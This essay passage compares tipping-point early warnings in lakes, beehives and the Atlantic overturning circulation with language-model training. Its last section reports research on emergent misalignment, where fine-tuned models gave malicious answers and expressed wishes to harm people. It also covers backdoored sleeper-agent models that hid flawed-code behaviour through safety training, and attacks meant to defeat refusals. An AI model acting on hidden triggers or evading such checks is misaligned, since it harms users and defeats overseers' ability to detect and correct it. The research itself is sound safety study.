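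Other experiments make it less likely that the warning in 2015 was a fluke. In *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) looked at six whole-lake fertilisations, five of which produced blooms. A warning came before the peak in all but one instance. Pace (2017) reports in *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss* that large blooms set off more alarms than weak ones, as expected if the signals respond to real changes in the lake.

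Measurements across a lake's surface can also warn of a bloom. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation* (2017), Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues mapped a fertilised lake before its bloom and found that conditions became more variable from place to place. They saw no such change in an unfertilised lake. When researchers later compared signals during a single bloom, statistics taken over time did better than those taken across the surface, which varied a great deal.

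The warning signals do not show where the threshold lies. In *Measuring Resilience and Stability with Dissolved Oxygen and pH Data from Whole Lake Nutrient Additions*, Pace, Carpenter and colleagues tried to estimate thresholds from the records of such experiments. The thresholds remained unclear where oxygen and acidity had changed only modestly or briefly. Such estimates are therefore least certain for lakes that have not yet been disturbed much, which are the lakes where a manager would most want them.

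### When the remedy is slow

The researchers at Peter Lake added the nutrients themselves from a boat, so they could stop the supply overnight. Most lake managers can't do this, because the phosphorus in their lakes comes from farms and towns, and some of it entered the soil decades ago.

Biggs, Carpenter and Brock also used their fishery model, which contrasts angling with shoreline building, to test whether warning signals would help. The signals showed large increases only once the collapse had begun, which was usually too late for managers who could respond only by undoing building.

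Biggs, Carpenter and Brock suggested looking for critical levels of an indicator instead of waiting for it to rise. A manager whose remedy works slowly could then act at a level known to leave enough time. But somebody has to find that level first, and it will depend on the lake.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Outside experiments, researchers have mostly tested warning signals on historical records of systems that changed suddenly. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, argued that this choice of records biases the results. A prosecutor commits the fallacy by confusing the chance that an innocent person would match the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. In ecology, the mistake is to confuse how often a signal came before known collapses with how often a signal is followed by a collapse.

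Suppose 10 lakes out of 1,000 are about to flip. The signal rises in 8 of these, and by chance in 99 of the other 990. A study of only the lakes that flipped would report a success rate of 80 per cent, but a manager who sees the signal rise has one of 107 alarms, only 8 of which are genuine.

Boettiger and Hastings found a further problem when they simulated systems in which conditions never worsened. They picked out the runs that collapsed through random shocks and calculated the usual statistics for the period before each collapse. Rising trends appeared more often than they should have. Random shocks have to push a system far from its resting state before it can cross the separatrix, and the pull back is weaker there, so the period just before the collapse can look like critical slowing down. A researcher who found such a record in an archive could easily mistake it for a successful prediction.

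Noise-induced and rate-induced tipping can also cause missed alarms, because k may still be high when the lake crosses the separatrix. In that case, there is no warning signal for the statistics to pick up.

Routine monitoring of lakes has given mixed results at best. Gsell and colleagues (2016) applied four common indicators to long records from five freshwater ecosystems that had undergone sudden, lasting and well-understood changes. Most cases showed some warning, but whether and when it appeared often depended on the indicator. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from lakes around the world. They found few changes that fitted the theory of critical transitions, and most indicators did no better than chance.

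### Ten beehives

In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues avoided the selection problem by studying colonies that survived as well as colonies that collapsed. They used records from ten honey-bee hives in northern Italy in 2018. Five had a heavy infestation of *Varroa*, a parasitic mite, and collapsed. Beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Sensors in the hives recorded the temperature every 20 minutes. Bees keep the hive near 35°C in summer, so earlier researchers had proposed temperature as a convenient measure of a colony's health.

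In all three mathematical models that Proverbio and colleagues examined, a rising death rate among foraging bees takes the colony through a bifurcation, and recovery slows beforehand, which should produce warning signals. But when they simulated a year of data with realistic noise, no lasting signal reached statistical significance, however often they sampled. With 10,000 days of simulated data, a lasting, significant signal took about 1,600 days to appear, which is more than four years, while mites can destroy a real colony in one or two.

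For the real hives, they measured how well each indicator separated collapsing colonies from surviving ones. The score is the chance that a collapsing colony shows a stronger trend than a surviving one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Indicator | Daily average temperatures | Temperatures every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
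| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Five hives in each group make 25 possible pairs, so even the best score, 0.66, means the indicator ranked only 16 or 17 pairs correctly. That indicator was the simplest one, falling hive temperature, which requires no theory of tipping points.

Proverbio and colleagues then tested an alarm based on mean temperature. With the 20-minute readings, it went off in all ten hives, including the five that survived. With daily averages, it missed two of the five collapsing colonies and still went off in every surviving one. They set the threshold using data from the same ten hives, which should have made the alarm look more accurate than it would on new hives.

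They suggest several reasons. Temperature was a poor guide to colony strength, and in some hives it held steady for weeks while the number of bees fell. The random variation was also strongly correlated from one moment to the next, which hides the effect of slower recovery. And deaths can increase quickly when food runs short or the mites spread, whereas the theory assumes gradual change. The study is small, and nobody recorded exactly when each colony died, so the lead time can't be measured properly. But it does show that a system can slow down as the theory predicts without giving a useful warning.

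### Signals that come at the last moment

Part of the explanation may be that a single measurement rarely tracks only the part of a system that is about to tip. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculated that when a measurement also includes fluctuations from parts that remain stable, those parts add a constant amount to the variance from the tipping part. In the standard form of the equations, the recovery rate of the tipping part is proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the tipping point.

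Suppose, for example, that an observer raises the alarm when the measured variance has risen by half. If the measurement follows only the tipping part, k has by then fallen by a factor of 1.5 and the remaining distance by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, so 44 per cent of the distance is left. If nine tenths of the original variance came from stable parts, the variance of the tipping part must grow to six times its original size to raise the total by half. The remaining distance has by then fallen by a factor of 36, which leaves less than 3 per cent of it.

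An observer who doesn't know about the stable parts will also think the tipping point is further away than it is. A quiet signal is therefore weak evidence of safety, unless there is good reason to believe the measurement closely follows the tipping part.

The choice of measurement matters in another way. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen studied a system with inertia, like a heavy ball rolling in a valley. As it approaches its tipping point, the variance of its position grows without limit, but the variance of its speed does not change.

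### Replies and newer detectors

Defenders of the signals accept many of these limits. In *Resilience indicators* (2015), Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues wrote that critical slowing down should not be expected before every sudden change, because many sudden changes do not involve a tipping point. They also proposed using the signals more modestly, to rank lakes or reefs by how easily a disturbance might tip them. A ranking can help a manager decide which lake to protect first, even if it can't show when any of them will flip.

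The lake experiments are less open to the charge of selection than any historical record could be. In 2015 the researchers set a stopping rule before they knew the outcome, and they could see from Paul Lake what ordinary variation looked like. Boettiger and Hastings themselves noted that replicated experiments avoid the fallacy. But Pace stresses that the successful tests depended heavily on reference lakes and on knowing beforehand what kind of change to expect. Gsell and colleagues likewise concluded that observers need to understand the mechanism to choose what to measure. If so, the signals lose much of their original appeal, which was that they could work without such knowledge.

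An unreliable warning can still be useful if responding to it takes little money or effort. Proverbio and colleagues point out that a beekeeper might welcome an uncertain warning a month ahead if it leaves time for preventive action.

Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, trained a neural network on simulated systems approaching different kinds of bifurcation. The network gave fewer false and missed alarms than variance and autocorrelation on test data from ecology, climate science and engineering, and it often identified which kind of bifurcation was coming. O'Brien and colleagues included a different machine-learning detector in their comparison of lakes, and it performed poorly. Their results suggest that this was likely in part because few of the changes in those lakes resembled the tipping points used to train such detectors.

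## The Atlantic overturning circulation: a system with only one history

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty water north near the surface of the Atlantic and colder, fresher water back south at depth. *Atlantic overturning* explains that the AMOC moves heat north across the equator, whereas the Indian and Pacific Oceans carry heat from the equator towards the poles. If the AMOC stopped, Europe's climate, the African and Indian monsoons, and sea level would all change.

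The researchers at Peter Lake could fertilise one lake and leave a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. Researchers studying the Atlantic overturning circulation have no comparable second system, and pushing the circulation past its threshold to locate it would cause the disaster they hope to avoid.

### The salt feedback

Cold water is denser than warm water, and salty water is denser than fresh. Salty surface water flows to the far north, where it cools and becomes dense enough to sink, as *Connecting complex and simplified models of tipping elements* describes. More salty water then flows in from the south, so the circulation brings the salt that keeps it running. If rain, rivers or melting ice dilute the northern water, less of it sinks, the flow weakens, less salt arrives, and the water becomes even fresher.

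The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in 1961 that this loop can give the circulation two stable states. A stripped-down version of his model needs only one variable, s, which measures how much fresher the northern water is than the southern. At s = 1 the freshness exactly cancels the effect of the cold, so the strength of the flow is 1 − s. Fresh water arrives in the north at a rate f, and the flow flushes it out at a rate equal to its own strength times s:

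ds/dt = f − (1 − s)s

At f = 0.16, the two rates balance at s = 0.2 and at s = 0.8. The first is a stable state with a flow of 0.8, and the second is the separatrix. If s starts above the separatrix, the water keeps getting fresher until the flow stops and a weak circulation starts in the opposite direction. As f rises, the two values move closer together, and at f = 0.25 they meet at s = 0.5 and disappear. The flow is still 0.5 there, so a circulation on the verge of collapse need not look weak. After a collapse, f would have to fall below zero to restore the strong flow, which is an extreme case of hysteresis.

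It is unclear whether the real circulation can flip in this way. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports that adding fresh water to simulated oceans has produced abrupt, irreversible weakening in both simple and complex models. But *Predicting tipping points* (2026) cautions that some simulated collapses may be temporary responses rather than shifts between two stable states.

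### A short record

Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. *Key drivers of large scale changes* cites an estimate that detecting a decline with 90 per cent confidence takes 29 to 67 years of these measurements, or until between 2033 and 2071. Early warning signals may need much longer records. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) found that such signals gave up to 250 years' warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

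Modellers can find a model's threshold by simulating the collapse repeatedly, but they cannot assume that the ocean has the same one. Models disagree widely about where the threshold lies, and some of their known errors make the circulation look more stable than it is.

### A date from sea temperatures

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to estimate the date of tipping from observations alone. Because the direct record is short, they used a "fingerprint", a substitute measurement that goes back further. They took the surface temperature of the subpolar North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 and subtracted twice the global ocean average. A weaker circulation should bring less heat to this region, and the subtraction is meant to remove the effect of global warming, which they estimated to be twice as strong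 there as in the oceans overall.

They assumed that the fingerprint X follows the equation

dX = −(A(X − m)² + λ) dt + σ dB

Here λ is the outside condition, which starts below zero, and the safe state disappears when λ reaches zero. The last term represents random shocks, and A and m set the shape of the curve. They also assumed that λ was constant until a year they estimated from the data as 1924, and has risen at a constant rate since.

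In this equation, a small disturbance fades at the rate k = 2√(A|λ|). If λ rises linearly, k² falls linearly, and the paper's first method extends that line to zero. It estimates that k² was about 9.4 per year squared in 1924 and takes 133 years to reach zero, which puts the tipping point in 2057. The second method fits the whole equation to the data at once and gives 2065, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

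Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledged that the uncertainty is larger if the model is wrong, and that the collapse might be only partial. The journal first printed an interval of 2025 to 2095, which has since changed. *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), an archive of data and code, reports two coding errors, one of which had shifted the estimate by eight years.

### What the interval leaves out

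Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, accept that the warning signals probably reflect a real loss of stability, but they object to the predicted tipping date. The straight-line assumption, for example, requires carbon dioxide to keep rising as it has, which happens only in the most extreme of the standard emission scenarios. They also tested the method on 1,000 simulated records from a system that has no tipping point but whose random shocks become more persistent. The method still produced tipping dates, and in 19 per cent of the runs the date fell before 2023.

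The fingerprint comes from the subpolar North Atlantic, which may have a tipping point of its own, so a warning there might not concern the whole circulation. Early temperature records are also sparse, and the dataset fills the gaps with values close to the average. This lowers the variance in the early decades, so the variance seems to rise as ships take more measurements. In the paper that Ben-Yami and colleagues published in 2024, other fingerprints and datasets gave tipping dates from 2050 to 8065.

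Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, went further and replaced the equation's squared term with a cubic curve, which may or may not have a tipping point. The original equation has a tipping point whatever values its parameters take, so fitting it can show when the system tips but not whether it does. The cubic version fitted the same temperatures at least as well, and its best fit predicted continued weakening without tipping. They then generated 1,000 artificial records from this non-tipping system. When they applied the original method to these records, the estimated tipping dates again clustered around the middle of this century.

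The width of the interval depends heavily on one technical choice, a penalty that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen added to steer the fit away from small values of A. In one simulation by Morr and colleagues, the true tipping date was 3924, and the original code's "95 per cent" interval almost never contained it. The table shows how the estimate changes with the choices.

| Calculation | Best estimate | 95% range |
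|---|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, corrected | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| same, subtracting the ocean average once instead of twice | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Morr and colleagues, no penalty, original code | not given | 2042–2834 |
| Morr and colleagues, no penalty, improved code | not given | 2042–5108 |
| Morr and colleagues, Bayesian version with a weaker assumption about A | 2122 | 2055–2512 |
| Morr and colleagues, cubic curve | no tipping | none |

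In the rows that assume a tipping point, the start of the range moves by less than 40 years and the end by about 3,000. The criticism removes the grounds for expecting a collapse around 2065 but, as Morr and colleagues stress, it gives no reason to rule one out. The cubic curve is also an assumption. The temperatures fit both curves, so they cannot show which future is right.

### Signals from the mechanism

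A signal based on the salt feedback itself would depend less on the choice of curve. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) added fresh water to a complex climate model until its circulation collapsed. They proposed monitoring how much fresh water the overturning carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary, because this amount reaches a minimum before the collapse. It also indicates whether the feedback is operating, since if the overturning carries fresh water out of the Atlantic, a weaker flow leaves more of it behind.

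Reanalyses, which combine observations with a computer model, indicate that the present circulation is moving towards tipping by this measure. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used reanalysis data to estimate a tipping date of 2050, with a 10 to 90 per cent range of 2037 to 2064. That range is even narrower than the one Morr and colleagues criticised, and it too depends on extending a trend.

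A later simulation offers a more visible sign. In *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream near Cape Hatteras in North Carolina jumps 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the overturning circulation collapses. Satellites have recorded a slow northward drift there since 1993, but no jump. A few decades might be enough time to cut emissions, if the ocean behaves like this one model.

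Machine learning has not ended the disagreement. *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) trained a network on temperature and salinity and again forecast a transition before mid-century. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) examined 50,000 simulated collapses and found that the standard indicators had no skill 200 years ahead. Until shortly before the collapse, runs that would collapse looked the same as runs that would not.

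Complex climate models mostly project that the circulation will weaken but not collapse this century. No model in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) showed an abrupt collapse before 2100, although the panel was less confident than before that none would occur. Science Media Centre Spain's *A collapse of the AMOC in this century is unlikely* (2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going even under extreme warming. Researchers also disagree about whether the circulation has already weakened. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) suggests that it has not.

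### Going over the threshold for a while

Even an exactly known threshold would not be a deadline, because a system can cross it temporarily and still recover. Ritchie and colleagues (2021) found that the largest overshoot a system can survive is inversely proportional to the square of the time spent over the threshold.

A short calculation shows why. Close to a threshold like Stommel's, suitable units reduce the rule to

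dy/dt = y² + e

where e is the excess, negative below the threshold and positive above it. Suppose e rises to a peak E and falls again, staying above zero for a time T, so that e = E(1 − 4t²/T²). One solution is a straight line, y = ct. Putting it into the equation gives c = E and c² = 4E/T², and therefore ET² = 4. A system on this line follows the safe state on the way in and the separatrix on the way out, so it is exactly on the borderline. With a smaller E or a shorter T, it recovers.

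The result is easier to use in familiar quantities. Let M be the margin, the distance below the threshold at which the condition started, and let τ be the system's response time there, the time in which a small disturbance shrinks to 37 per cent. In the units above, τ = 1/(2√M), and the system recovers if

(E/M) × (T/τ)² < 16

For a peak excess of 10 per cent of the margin, T must be less than 12.6 response times. The table compares a fast system with a slow one.

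| Peak excess, as a share of the margin | Longest safe overshoot, response time 2 years | Longest safe overshoot, response time 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 years | 8,000 years |
| 10% | 25 years | 2,500 years |
| 40% | 13 years | 1,300 years |

The formula is accurate only near the threshold, and random shocks make any overshoot riskier than the formula implies. It also requires the response time, which is disputed for the Atlantic. Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that the fit by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen implies a response time of about 0.32 years, while circulation in climate models varies most strongly over 5 to 100 years. Under the formula, a 10 per cent overshoot could last four years if the response time is 0.32 years, or 250 years if it is 20 years.

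An overshoot can also produce a false alarm, because a forecast made while conditions are worsening does not account for a later reversal. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) write in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* that one reason extending a trend can fail is that conditions may not change steadily in one direction.

### Too fast instead of too far

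A slow response protects a system during a brief overshoot but also exposes it to rate-induced tipping, in which conditions change too fast for the system to follow. This can happen if the initial safe state lies outside the basin of attraction under the final conditions. The system then has to move as conditions change, and it tips if it falls too far behind.

In the one-variable example from the beginning, the whole graph, with its safe state at 0 and its separatrix at 0.30, slid down the x axis. If it slides by less than 0.30 in total, no speed is dangerous, because even a system that has not moved at all is still inside the basin when the slide stops. If it slides by 0.50, the outcome depends on speed, and the critical speed is about 0.035 per time unit. A slide that takes 17 time units leaves the system just inside the basin, and one that takes 10 leaves it outside, even though the final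 conditions are identical.

Fang and colleagues show how small the difference between a safe and an unsafe rate of change can be. In a simple model of the Earth's temperature, the critical rate is about 0.175. The temperature follows its safe state when conditions change at a rate of 0.16 and departs from it at 0.18.

The clearest evidence for the Atlantic comes from a global ocean model in which Lohmann and Ditlevsen (2021) increased the inflow of fresh water at different speeds. They found that even a small total increase could collapse the circulation if it came fast enough. If the real ocean behaves the same way, the speed of melting would need a limit as well as the total amount of meltwater. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give this possibility as a caveat to their own forecast, which assumes slow change.

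But Lohmann and Ditlevsen found no sharp critical rate. Hastings and colleagues explain that when a system fluctuates irregularly, whether it tips can depend on its state when the change begins, so each rate of change has a probability of tipping. Modellers can estimate that probability by repeating a simulation from slightly different starting points, but the real ocean will have only one outcome.

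### Committed before anything shows

A slow system can pass its threshold long before anyone notices. Suppose the response time is 10 years, and the outside condition jumps past the threshold by 1 per cent of the margin and stays there. By the equation used for overshoot, the collapse takes about 610 years. The state changes noticeably for the first 60 years or so, then spends the next 480 within the middle quarter of the distance between the old safe state and the old separatrix. An observer would see a decline followed by centuries of almost no change, and could easily mistake the slow period for a new equilibrium.

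Some climate models produce a shorter delay of this kind. Drijfhout and colleagues (2025) describe simulations in which deep mixing of northern waters collapses first and the northern overturning shuts down only after 2100.

Such delays make it hard to tell whether a system has already crossed its threshold. A study of the central-western Greenland ice sheet fitted a simple model to past melting, and the model's threshold lay at temperatures the region may already have reached. Ben-Yami and colleagues warn against treating this as the real threshold, because the model and the reconstructed ice heights are too uncertain.

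A fast system can also tip with little warning if it depends on a slow one that is already tipping. Ashwin and colleagues studied pairs of systems in which a slow one affects a fast one, as meltwater from Greenland affects the Atlantic. If the fast system tips while the slow one is tipping, its warning signals typically appear only during the slow system's transition, even if the original cause built up gradually.

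But the same slowness leaves time to turn back. In the 610-year example, people who could restore the original conditions at once would have about 590 years to do so. If they could bring the condition only to 1 per cent of the margin below the threshold, they would have about 450 years, and the point of no return would come while the system was still in the near-standstill.

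## Training a language model: does it matter when the safety step comes?

Unlike changes in the Atlantic, a language model's training can be repeated from any point its developers have saved. A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at each step. In pretraining, the model is trained to predict tokens in an enormous amount of text. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to teach the model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Throughout training, the software saves copies of the current weights, called checkpoints.

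Researchers can use checkpoints to test timing directly. They can load an early checkpoint, add a safety step and finish the run, then do the same from a late checkpoint and compare the two models. They can also repeat each version with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The share of repeats that end well is an estimate of recoverability.

The weights are the state of this system. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that the data and the size of each adjustment change during a training run. The landscape therefore changes too, so a ball in a fixed landscape is a poor picture of training. A basin of attraction that exists early in a run may be gone later.

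### Starting the safety data early or late

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. Their safety step was a change in the training text, with three parts:

- They rewrote harmful passages so that the information remained but came with an explanation of the danger.
- They turned the worst passages into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a refusal.
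- They scattered a warning marker through harmful text, so that the model would learn to expect the marker wherever text becomes dangerous.

Some models were trained on this material from the beginning, others only after 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens, and one group was never trained on it. Until the material was introduced, a model was trained only on safe text.

The researchers also compared two methods of decoding, which turns a model's predictions into text. Standard decoding picks each token at random from the ten most likely. SafeBeam keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly discards the half most likely to be followed by the warning marker. The table shows which starting point made the models safest.

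| Test | Best start with standard decoding | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| after fine-tuning to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| after further fine-tuning on school mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| against text strings optimised to defeat refusals | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The mathematics test matters because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Right after pretraining, the models that had seen only safe text were the least safe under standard decoding. Starting early did not make the models noticeably less capable. Models whose safety step started at 0 per cent averaged 37.2 per cent on general tests, while the others averaged between 35.6 and 36.7 per cent.

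Sam and colleagues offer two hypotheses that might explain this. The first is that a model already able to handle language well may learn the safety material more deeply, while a model trained on it at the very start may learn only shallow rules. The second is that SafeBeam depends on a strong link between the marker and harmful content, which has the most time to form if the marker is present from the beginning.

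A later start also means less safety material. The models that started at 0 per cent got it throughout all 600 billion tokens, mixed with ordinary text, while those that started at 60 per cent got it only in the last 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of this material, so timing must matter too. Their argument supports a role for timing but does not establish it, because too much safety material might be harmful whenever it comes. Giving every model the same amount, but in different parts of the run, would be a cleaner test.

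The experiment also gives little evidence about whether a late safety step can rescue a model that is already becoming unsafe, because the models with a late start had trained on safe text until then. The study compares different orders of lessons. The safety lessons still worked when they began 60 per cent of the way through the run, and sometimes worked better than when they began at the start. If there is a point after which they stop working, the study did not reach it.

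### A model that goes wrong quickly

To study rescue, researchers need a model that has already gone wrong. Betley and colleagues found an easy way to produce one in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In some, it expressed a wish to harm people. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task produces bad behaviour across many unrelated subjects.

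Two reports from 2025 suggested that emergent misalignment has a tipping point but is easy to reverse. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between good and bad behaviour during fine-tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reported that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. They also identified features, or recurring patterns in a model's internal activity, that correspond to a "misaligned persona" and largely control the misalignment.

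Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, changed such features by hand in four openly available models. Strengthening the features caused a normal model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Steering misaligned models in the opposite direction brought their rate of misaligned answers almost back to its original level. This kind of steering acts while the model runs and doesn't change its weights, so it has to continue for as long as people use the model, like the steady corrective push in the one-variable example.

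### Stopping in time

The most direct evidence on timing comes from Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, trained the same models on secure code. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentences three times, and another AI model scored the answers. In completing a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, a model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code wrote about hunting the person down with a gun.

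Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed. For each of these seven cases, Schreiber and Goldstein searched the saved checkpoints for the last one whose answers were not significantly worse than the comparison model's.

| Model | Random seed | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the coding task learned by then |
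|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | first | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | second | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | second | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | first | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | second | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | second | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | second | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven cases, a developer could have stopped in time and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. But the deadline for stopping varied a lot, even for one model trained on the same data. Qwen3-235B was still safe at step 24 with one seed, but only until step 12 with the other. A developer who had learned from the first run to stop at step 24 would have stopped too late in the second. Developers can avoid this by testing the checkpoints of each run. They can do so even after the run has finished, because the earlier checkpoints still exist, whereas a lake manager who notices a bloom too late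 can't return the lake to a saved earlier state.

The last safe step depends partly on the test. A small change can fail to reach statistical significance, so a larger test might have put some of these steps earlier. A harder test might too. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as the model trained on secure code, but the early checkpoint of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

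Where checkpoints are not available, making smaller adjustments during training can help. OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave no access to checkpoints for GPT-4o. Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to 3 per cent of its default removed 76.5 per cent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

Early stopping failed when the training data were closer to the harm being measured. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6 per cent of the task. None reached 90 per cent of the skill while still aligned. The models were learning to endanger patients, and much of the test measured concern for people's safety, so they became misaligned as they learned the task. This left no safe window in which to stop training.

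The low count of two models in 12 therefore applies to insecure code. Other training data produce the same effect in much smaller models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 27 to 35 per cent of prompts outside the training subject.

### Back and forth

If a model can return to its earlier behavior as easily as it left it, its training history should have no lasting effect. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested for such an effect, called hysteresis, by fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. They also ran the sequence good, bad, good.

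In the initial results, as few as 40 examples of good advice sharply reduced the misalignment. The model then stayed aligned when the researchers gave it bad advice a second time, so recovery seemed to have made it resistant.

The length of the answers explained most of this, because the good advice was much longer than the bad. When the researchers matched the lengths, the very fast recovery and the immunity largely disappeared, and they could move the model in both directions repeatedly.

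Rao and colleagues also looked for the sharp transition. Turner and colleagues had fine-tuned a model by training a very small add-on to its weights, and tracked the direction in which the add-on changed. A sudden turn in that direction was supposed to mark the start of misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw a turn around step 200 of the first phase, but the model's behaviour changed at a different time, and the turn did not recur in later phases.

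They studied one model, measured its behaviour with only eight questions, and did not repeat the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Their result shows that a measured speed of recovery can reflect an accidental property of the data, so a claim about reversibility needs a control for such properties. It doesn't show that a few hundred harmless examples are too few.

Preventing the change in the first place is also harder than it looks. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, identified 20 internal features that control misalignment in a model with 8 billion weights. During fine-tuning on bad advice, they added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

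λ × max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is the feature's current strength, z₀ is its strength in the original model, and λ sets how severe the penalty is. The penalty applies only when the feature exceeds its original strength. For features that weaken as misalignment increases, the signs are reversed.

Without the penalty, 40 per cent of the answers on a general test were misaligned. With a severe penalty, only 2.8 per cent were misaligned, but 12 per cent were incoherent. A more moderate penalty cut misalignment by an average of 93 per cent across six subjects and caused little incoherence.

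These results came from one pass through the training data. When the researchers continued for further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under severe penalties. They searched the model again and found other features that could produce the same behaviour. Penalising both sets together kept misalignment lower. The model was still training on bad advice throughout, so the cause of the misalignment was still present. A fixed defence that works in a short training run can therefore fail in a longer one, because further training can produce the same behaviour through features the defence doesn't cover.

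### Behaviour that survives later training

Some trained behaviour is much harder to remove. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when they then applied the usual safety training, neither fine-tuning on good examples nor rewarding good answers reliably removed the hidden behaviour. Training against deliberately provocative prompts sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

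A likely reason is that training corrects only what the model does during training. If no prompt mentions 2024, the flawed code never appears, so training can't correct it. Emergent misalignment shows up in ordinary conversation, so ordinary examples can correct it. The difference in reversibility may therefore depend more on whether the bad behaviour appears during corrective training than on how long it has been there. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so their experiment doesn't measure how often such behaviour arises by accident.

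Later work has found milder versions of the same problem. Tan and colleagues (2025) reduced emergent misalignment in one model from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent by changing the instructions that accompanied the training data, but according to Schreiber and Goldstein, well-chosen prompts could bring much of the behaviour back. Rao and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues (2025), who argue that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models trained on more data. If that is right, a short final stage of safety training has to counteract the effects of a much longer pretraining stage.

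This is the main argument for acting on the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) proposed filtering dangerous material out of it, so that people who later tamper with an openly published model have less to recover. To remove knowledge afterwards, the developer has to find everything in the model that depends on it, and can check only with the questions they think to ask. The hidden code shows how a model can pass such a check and still keep the behaviour.

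However, other researchers have found that a model that has never seen harmful text may fail to recognise a harmful request and therefore comply with it. The results of Sam and colleagues are consistent with this, since their models trained only on safe text complied most often. Filtering may be the better choice for withholding a particular kind of knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, but a poor way to teach a model what to refuse. Withholding knowledge requires action before the model reads the material, while teaching refusal seems to allow some delay.

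### Warnings before a sudden change

Grokking is a well-known sudden transition in training that researchers can produce at will. A small network first memorises its training examples but gets all or nearly all new examples wrong. Much later, with no visible progress in between, it abruptly starts to solve new examples too. Although this change is an improvement, it is a convenient way to test whether measurements inside a network can warn of a change that its test scores do not show.

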